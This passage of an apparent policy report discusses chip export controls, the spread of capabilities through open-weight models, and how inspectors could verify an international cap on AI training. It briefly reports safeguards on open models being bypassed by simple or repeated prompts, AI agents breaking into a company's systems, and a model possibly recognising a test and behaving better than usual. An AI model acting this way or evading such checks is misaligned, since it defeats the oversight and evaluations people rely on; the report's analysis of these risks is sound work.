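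Predictability may matter as much as fairness. Between January 2025 and November 2026, a buyer in Singapore faced first the prospect of a national ration, then no ration, then a licence requirement that exempted American companies. Over the same period, China went from near-certain refusal to case-by-case review, and Congress now wants to ban its best remaining option. A government is unlikely to accept lasting obligations in return for access that a new administration or committee chairman could withdraw within a year.

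Defenders of the controls reply that selling freely would end the leverage altogether. A seller can attach conditions before delivery but can't recall a chip from a foreign data centre afterwards. The buyer will want a replacement within several years, which preserves some influence, but training a model takes only a few months. Governments would also know much less about who owns large clusters, which they would need to know to enforce any cap on training. Unrestricted sales would narrow the American lead too, and in the race model from Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower lead reduces safety unless enmity falls by at least the same proportion.

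Supporters of chip sales instead expect leverage to come from the cost of switching away from American chips and software, as with the American AI Exports Program. This argument is less convincing for China, whose government has spent years trying to avoid such dependence.

Both kinds of leverage would weaken if Chinese companies became able to make competitive chips in quantity, because other countries could then buy from them too. Estimates of when that might happen differ widely, partly because they depend on whether the MATCH Act passes and whether the Netherlands and Japan go along with it. Since 2022, the United States and its partners have used access to chips to obtain promises about resale. If China took until the early 2030s to catch up, they would have a few years in which they could still use that access to obtain commitments on safety.

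## What changes when capable models can be downloaded or copied?

Chip controls can limit who trains a frontier model, but they matter much less once a developer has published a model's weights. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models on sale, and about six months behind in hacking. No agreement can recall a model after its release. A limit on frontier development therefore only delays the spread of a dangerous ability, and the value of the delay depends on how governments use the time.

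### How an ability spreads

A new ability usually appears first in a model that runs only on its developer's computers, where the developer can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts. The ability then gets cheaper to use. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the price of the cheapest model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favours open software.

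Training also gets cheaper as chips improve and researchers find algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Rivals catch up, partly by distilling stronger models, and some of them publish their own models' weights. Engineers also make models smaller. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

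### The gap in months

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, based on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

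Epoch AI used its own index to average the gap between open-weight and frontier models over the first months of 2026, and Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, estimate the gap for hacking alone.

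| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
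| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Four months is the best single figure for general ability because it averages over several releases. Raschka's number depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. The gap isn't clearly closing. Epoch AI's average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, although AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than behind the best ones on sale.

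The clearest case comes from hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working methods of breaking in through a software flaw) by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry's estimate of the gap for the same model is only a month or two longer.

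A few months can still make a large difference. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

### Why leaders stay ahead while others catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how falling costs help both leaders and followers. A developer spends i dollars on training. The price of chips determines how many operations that buys, H(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well the resulting model performs:

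p = A(H(i))

Both H and A improve over time, so reaching a given performance p costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget i also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and the cost of training a model with that ability falls threefold a year. It costs about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two, so a much smaller company can build one. But a developer that spends $100 million at that point gets what $900 million would have bought at the start, and may discover new abilities in models that the smaller company can't afford to train.

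The threefold rate is an older estimate for algorithms alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to show that a model needing 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024, and adds that computing power also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate. They combined 38 sets of tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability, C, and related it to the computation F used in training:

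C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much ability extra computation adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k as 0.168 by comparing small and large models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained each family with the same methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With C held constant, ln F can therefore fall by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year, so the computation needed falls about sixfold each year. Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got 2.5-fold, though his figure mainly concerns the cost of running models.

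| Yearly fall in computation | Source | Cost after two years | If chips also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli | $16 million | $9.4 million |
| 3-fold | *Mechanisms to Verify* | $11 million | $6.6 million |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | $2.8 million | $1.6 million |

The sixfold rate is the most relevant current estimate because it measures training, but it is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall each year, so a training cost of $100 million could be anywhere from $40,000 to $100 million two years later. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate from only three families.

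Leaders also keep spending more. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation behind the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, after two years a leader would have the equivalent of 225 times its original computation (25 × 9). The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits, which software could do almost perfectly by the early 2000s. If a dangerous ability reached a ceiling, defenders could no longer count on having a better model than the attacker.

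### How much of the catching up is copying

Training a model of a given ability takes less computation each year, but that can't fully explain why the gap is so short. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation to train. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, it would have dropped by a factor of only 2.3 in that time, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Moonshot's engineers may have been unusually good, or Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, may be too high. Distillation could account for the rest.

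American officials attribute much of it to distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. American agencies made this accusation in September against companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

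Both sides are partly right. Developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the technique is not itself illegal. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models, and defending distillation does not rebut the charge of using fake accounts. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

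Whether Chinese developers mostly copy American models or do their own research matters for a safety agreement. If they mostly copy, a pause by American companies would leave them with nothing new to copy, so they would catch up and then slow down. If they mostly do their own research, they would soon pull ahead. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, so Zhipu could hardly have collected many of its answers, which is some evidence for independent research. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI says also made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that April, was on sale, so Zhipu could have collected answers from it.

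### Who relies on Chinese models

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, publishes the best public ranking of which models developers use. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models by volume of text in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The ranking does not count people who run downloaded models on their own servers, as many large companies do.

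Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

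These details come from an inquiry by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who published their findings on 20 November. Their accusation is in the title of the official announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) and to support American alternatives.

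China has publicly called the inquiry political. In August the state-run newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese industry experts who attributed the inquiry to American fear of losing technological dominance and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). Their point about costs is fair, since the chairs concede that American developers have yet to match the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility.

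The comparison with Huawei is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, which is expensive but much quicker than rebuilding a phone network. A company that holds the weights can also keep using them whatever Beijing does. But it would still depend on Chinese developers for better versions. The House Homeland Security Committee also notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

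There is less evidence about poorer countries. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions in the second half of 2025, but that estimate includes its free chatbot, which users don't download. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Closed models were more widely used than open ones only in South America and Western Europe. The survey doesn't separate Chinese models from others.

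### The case for and against publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights helps people who can't afford the best closed models or can't rely on a connection to them. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. AISI, which worries about misuse, also says that users can keep their data private, adapt the model, and count on it not to change or disappear.

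Open weights also make threats from foreign suppliers less effective. In the earlier payoff model, the country at 27% use would gain 2.3% of a year's income by signing an agreement, but it would refuse because it would lose 5.4% if its supplier cut it off in response. If downloaded models could replace three-fifths of what it lost, the cutoff would cost it only 2.2%, and it would sign. A supplier pressing the country to accept safety rules would also lose influence.

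Downloading a model is easier than using it, however. In Mozilla's survey, open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and 31% of developers in South Asia complained that they lacked specialist support, compared with 17% in Western Europe and Israel. The largest models also need expensive servers. On the index Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the leader, while the best open model of any size is three points behind. Publishing weights therefore narrows the gap in access more for countries that already have engineers and data centres.

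The main argument against publishing a model is that the developer loses control of its safeguards. A company that runs its own model can monitor requests and ban users. After publication, it can only rely on the model's training to refuse, and the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing such safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. AISI's testers had little trouble with other open models, and got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by asking again a few times.

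Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that downloadable models help defenders too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The safety advocate Henry Papadatos replied that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

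Papadatos's argument is stronger for models that can build exploits, at least until defenders have had time to prepare. Delangue's is stronger for most of what people in poorer countries want from AI, which doesn't require the newest model. A year-old model can diagnose cassava disease just as well as a new one. But general-purpose models combine useful and dangerous abilities, so a developer can't release a model's ability to translate while withholding its ability to hack.

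### What a limit on development can still do

An agreement signed in 2027 would not remove GLM-5.3 from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. They could keep modifying it, and signatories could not bind them. Limits on development can affect only abilities that no published model has yet.

For those abilities, the time gained depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose a dangerous ability would cost $100 million to train today, and an agreement prevents anyone from spending more than $10 million on a training run. The ability comes within the limit after

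t = ln(100 / 10) / ln(r)

years, where r is the yearly fall in cost. That is 2.1 years at a threefold fall and 1.3 years at sixfold. To keep the ability out of reach for longer, governments would have to lower the cap by the same factor every year, and each reduction would affect more companies in more countries. Pilz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a pause among leading developers, which they think would probably work only while few others have the ability.

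### Using the delay to prepare

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users. They propose that leading developers tell governments what their models can do, and that governments then pay for defences or restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. Some abilities may favour attackers so heavily that no defence works, and governments would then have to try to stop those abilities from spreading.

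Defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the software's owner fixes it and they install the fix. In the meantime, a published fix can show attackers where to look. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

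Countries that are slow to install repairs would gain less from the delay. Suppose organisations in one country repair 20% of their remaining vulnerable machines each month, and those in another repair 5%. After five months, 33% of the machines in the first country are still vulnerable (0.8⁵), compared with 77% in the second (0.95⁵). Five more months would cut these shares to 11% and 60%. Helping the slower country repair 10% a month would cut its share to 59% within the original five months, about the same as doubling the delay.

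Attacks in late 2026 suggest that many organisations, even in rich countries, used the available time badly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of each other, and the US House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool with a DeepSeek model.

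It is unclear how much open weights contributed to these attacks. Attackers also bought illicit access to closed models, and not all the Japanese breaches necessarily involved AI. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. That supports using a delay to prepare, but it also shows that a warning alone isn't enough.

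South Korea and Japan have plenty of engineers, but also many online services that attackers could find. Countries with few security specialists usually have fewer such services but are less able to protect them. They would need foreign help to make much use of the delay to prepare for hacking, but precautions taken elsewhere could help protect them from engineered diseases. If every company that makes DNA to order screened its customers, people in countries with no such company would be safer too, whereas a software fix protects only the machines that receive it.

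## Can an agreement be checked when AI is spread so unevenly?

Inspectors could start counting AI chips almost immediately, but no government can yet check in detail what another country's data centres are computing. The agreements reached so far avoid this problem. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

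A limit on frontier models would need much more. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), each company wants proof that its rivals have slowed down too. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter and found that none of the technology for providing this proof is mature and that barely 50 people worldwide work on it.

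### What inspectors would have to establish

Under most proposals, each government would declare its large data centres and what they do, and inspectors would look for false statements and omissions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into four checks. For a cap on training, inspectors would confirm that (1) each declared training run happened as described, (2) it stayed under the cap and the model passed any required tests, (3) the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and (4) the country had no undeclared large data centres.

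A government that wants to break the cap needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, it would hide a data centre and have a 20% chance of being caught.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement countries could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

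| Subject of the agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

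A cap on training belongs in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues answered "yes" even though they assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could easily spread training over many sites. Their answer does depend on the five years of effort, which governments have hardly begun.

### Finding the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a register of chips that starts at the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitably advanced chips in 2023, so monitors could record the identity number of every chip as it was made. Each company that handled a chip would report passing it on, and a directory would list the final owner. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and ask their owners to show them.

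The register would be weakest for the millions of chips sold before it existed. Inspectors would have to trace these through sales records and owners' declarations.

Inspectors could also locate a chip from a distance by timing its replies to messages from several servers. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 1,500 kilometres in five milliseconds, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that this works only if nobody can extract the secret key with which the chip signs its replies. Existing chips probably need better protection for that key first. Inspectors need no new technology to count chips in person and install cameras.

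MIRI's researchers would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because a developer could spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. Satellite images, heat readings and suppliers' records can still help identify suspicious sites, but Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements because a determined government could disguise a building.

The concentration of computing power in a few countries and companies makes inspection much easier. If one site in the world is breaking the rules and inspectors visit 20 randomly chosen sites a year, they have a 50% chance of visiting it that year when there are 40 sites, but only a 5% chance when there are 400. With 400 sites, they would need 200 visits a year to get back to 50%. If the violation were spread over five sites, inspectors would need to reach only one of them, and their chance of doing so would be 98% with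 40 sites and 23% with 400.

A short list of sites also reduces false alarms. Suppose one site is violating the agreement, and inspectors visit every site, recognise a violation 90% of the time and wrongly suspect 2% of honest operators. On average, they would accuse about eight honest operators if there were 400 sites, but fewer than one if there were 40. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in steps, first asking for an explanation, then moving on to closer inspection or a temporary pause.

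The list will probably grow as more governments seek data centres of their own, even if only a few companies train frontier models.

### What a size threshold leaves out

Governments could shorten the list by inspecting only large sites. If 40 of the 400 sites held more than 10,000 chips each, 20 visits would again give a 50% chance of finding a violator among them, but no chance of finding one at the other 360. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller projects would mean intruding on many more businesses and eventually on ordinary people's computers.

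Even a site with 5,000 chips could repeat the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek's V3 training run in 23 days. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and medium-sized companies, including some in countries that could never build a frontier model.

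Even that threshold might become too high. If DeepSeek's chips are treated as H100s, sixteen chips would need about 20 years to repeat its training run with 2024 methods. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, two years of progress would cut this to just over two years. At the less certain sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), it would take less than seven months. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, as they would a cap on training. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification can't hold back a given ability indefinitely and should give defenders time to prepare.

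Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, because a cap on computation doesn't stop researchers from getting more out of each operation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), another MIRI paper, studies how governments could check such restrictions. These restrictions are harder to verify than chip limits because ideas leave no physical trace, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

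A cap on training also doesn't cover what data centres do with finished models, such as running thousands of copies to do AI research. MIRI's researchers suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the building. They could still run a model that answers customers' questions, but they couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. The limit would do nothing about an existing model that was already dangerous.

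### What the chips have been doing

Shavit's method for checking computations relies on small records saved during each training run. While a developer trains a model, every chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, software built into the chip would save a copy of that part for the developer to keep. It would also store a hash of the copy, a short code that acts as a fingerprint, where inspectors could find it. Changing the copy would change the hash, so the developer couldn't swap in a different one later unnoticed.

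The developer would also keep a record of the training data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose a few short stretches of training and repeat them on a computer that both sides trusted. If the results roughly matched the saved versions, the record would probably be genuine, and the inspectors could calculate how much computation the run had used.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4,000 of them for a month. If each chip saves a copy about once every ten days, 95% of the 4,000 will hold evidence by the end of the month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.8% chance of revealing the run (0.04 × 0.95), and the number of chips to inspect for a 90% chance of finding it is

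n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.038) ≈ 60

If the country had a million chips and used the same 4,000, inspectors would need to examine about 605.

Shavit estimated how much inspection would be needed worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. Inspectors looking for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding it within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

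Detecting smaller training runs takes more inspectors. If a dangerous ability needs a third as much computation each year, the number of inspectors needed rises from 232 to about 700 after one year and 2,100 after two. If it needs a sixth as much each year, the number rises to about 1,400 and then 8,400. A body the size of the IAEA could therefore watch the largest training runs, but could soon be too small to watch for the smaller runs that reproduce older abilities.

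Much of Shavit's proposal still needs research. Nobody has shown that a developer couldn't fake a convincing training record. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features, and software can't easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

Later researchers have looked for ways to monitor chips from outside. In one approach, the operator of a data centre declares every job, and inspectors repeat a sample of them and compare the declared total with power meter readings. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the meters were accurate to within 5%, the operator could hide up to 360,000 chip-hours a month, so hiding a run like DeepSeek's would take about eight months. With the same meters at a site with 100,000 chips, the operator could hide more than one such run every month. Concentrating chips in large sites makes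 the sites easier to find, but inspectors need more accurate meters at the biggest ones.

Other devices would record the data passing between chips, but researchers disagree about how soon they could be ready. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install external devices in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the fastest connections are inside proprietary equipment that manufacturers would have to redesign. Devices placed further away would be easier to add but would record only part of the traffic. MIRI's researchers estimate that engineers could develop one kind of add-on device in less than two years. These estimates cover different devices, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long installation at scale would take. A system that has to resist a government trying to defeat it therefore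 seems more likely to take a few years than a few months.

### Whether the required tests took place

A government that required safety tests would need to know that the model a company sold was the one that had been tested. The company could register a hash of the model's weights before the test, and inspectors could later compare it with the hash of the model in use. The test could run on chips with confidential computing, a feature meant to keep data hidden even from the computer's owner, so that the company wouldn't learn the questions and the testers wouldn't get the weights. The only output would be a result such as "pass" or "fail".

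Britain's AISI has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. The quality of the tests is a harder problem. A hash can show that a company tested the right model, but not whether the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or whether anyone tested for the ability that turned out to be dangerous.

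### Asking the people involved

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to ready, because they need no new hardware. Governments would agree on what employees may reveal, give them regular private contact with inspectors, and perhaps pay rewards. An interviewer might also notice that two engineers describe the same project differently.

Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people it would be 18%. A government planning to cheat would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the true chances are lower. They will fall further as AI does more of the research and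 projects need fewer people.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human inspectors make an agreement possible now. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. The Institute for Progress agrees that governments could use intrusive methods today, but wants better technology so that they can limit dangerous activities without shutting down whole data centres. The two mostly disagree about what governments would tolerate. Inspectors who read everything would learn a rival's best research ideas along with any violations. Leaked ideas would do less harm while both sides were holding back, but they could be very valuable once the agreement ended.

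### Who can do the checking

Few governments could use these methods alone, given the shortage of expertise that the United Nations' scientific panel found. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

The two leading powers aren't fully prepared either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has an institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. An American order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities, but companies take part voluntarily. In China, many ministries and agencies share responsibility for the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends that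 the two governments share methods of testing for abilities such as designing new pathogens, partly because technical research on frontier safety is newer in China.

A country such as Kenya or Thailand would have to rely on somebody else's findings. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could trust the United States to look for Chinese violations and China to look for American ones, since each wants to catch the other. That would work best for violations that one side commits and the other dislikes, and badly if both powers preferred to overlook something or if one exaggerated its evidence. In early 2003 American officials wrongly argued that Iraq was reviving its nuclear weapons programme, while the IAEA reported no evidence that it was.

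The IAEA exists largely to solve this problem. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Inspectors who work for all the members report on each state's compliance, so a small country doesn't need its own nuclear experts to learn whether its neighbours are keeping the treaty. Pooling inspectors is also much cheaper. If 100 governments each made Shavit's worldwide check separately, they would need 23,200 inspectors in total instead of 232.

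*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's methods one by one with the needs of AI agreements. Inspectors could easily use several of them at data centres, including cameras, seals and checks of building plans. Judging a model is harder than measuring uranium, so an AI agency would also need people who could test models, and it would compete for them with companies that pay far more.

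The main difference between inspecting nuclear programmes and inspecting AI is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept them only voluntarily. An agreement on frontier AI would have to put inspectors in the most powerful states first, because most of the chips and all of the leading developers are there. Countries that use little AI might welcome inspectors, but there would be little to inspect.

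The IAEA also depends on its stronger members, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. In the earlier example with 400 sites, suppose an agency lists 40 suspicious ones, with an 80% chance that the violator is among them. Inspectors who visited 20 of the 40 would find the violator 40% of the time instead of 5%. The countries able to supply such a list would have a lot of influence over whom the inspectors visited.

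Uppsala University (2026) analysed past treaties and found that states most often inspect each other directly, though some treaties create a new body or use an existing one. A mixture would suit AI. The United States and China could inspect each other's largest sites, and an international body could attend those inspections, report to other countries, and inspect data centres elsewhere. Malaysia's government, for example, might accept international inspectors more readily than American ones.

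### Secrets and reluctant governments

Companies would object that inspectors could steal their weights, data and methods, which may be worth billions of dollars. Much of the technical work is meant to answer this objection. Shavit would let companies hand over only hashes at first, then bring the real files to a trusted computer with no outside connection. Owners could also remove the storage from their chips and send them to a neutral site, so that inspectors need not enter the building. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules credible without exposing state or company secrets.

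The parties would still have to trust the neutral data centre's chips. An American company designs the leading ones and a Taiwanese factory makes them, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect hidden features. According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest making the monitoring devices with older, simpler technology, which both sides could produce together or test. This would address the concern for meters and network equipment, but not fully for the advanced chips that inspectors would use to repeat parts of a training run.

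Military secrets are harder to protect, and governments would probably demand an exemption for military data centres. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest known machines, so exempting 5% of each country's total would leave the United States with about five times as much unmonitored computing power. China would probably want to exempt the same absolute amount as the United States, which would be about a quarter of China's total.

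A treaty on AI might cover known civilian data centres and leave out military ones. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, compares this with the nuclear test ban of 1963. That treaty left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks, so both sides could go on testing underground. Harack and colleagues suggest building AI facilities away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors could enter the facilities without learning about the military sites. This would help with ordinary data centres, but not with a military that was training a frontier model.

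Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and the United States and Russia later allowed random inspections of each other's missiles. Better verification methods helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. But those inspectors counted missiles that governments owned, while AI inspectors would have to enter private companies and examine products that millions of people use. Chatham House judged that China can't accept direct outside access to confidential weights. A test that reveals only a pass or a fail might be easier to accept, though no government has yet said it would accept one.

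*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that the two countries need more research, testing and contact with officials to find arrangements that both could accept. The Institute for Progress proposes building a pilot data centre and holding a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating on them undetected. Chinese engineers would need to take part in such tests, because Beijing would have little reason to trust a system that only Americans had tried to break.

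## What bargains could bring in both heavy and light users of AI?

Countries that use AI heavily and countries that hardly use it could both join a safety agreement if it gave them different duties, as two older treaties did. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives poorer countries more time and pays their costs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Most proposed AI bargains borrow from one of these treaties.

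### More time and a fund

In the 1980s richer countries made and used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Cuts in those countries alone would have lost their effect as people elsewhere bought refrigerators. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original listed chemicals per person a year, weighted by how much each damages the ozone layer. The country had to stay within that limit during the delay. China and India had about two billion people in 1990, so the limit allowed them about 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world production in the mid-1980s.

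Members kept a similar gap for chemicals they added later. The richer countries' dates below come from the amended *Montreal Protocol* (1987), and the others from its Article 5.

| Chemicals | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | End by 2005 | End by 2015 |
| HCFCs, early substitutes for CFCs | End by 2020 | End by 2030 |
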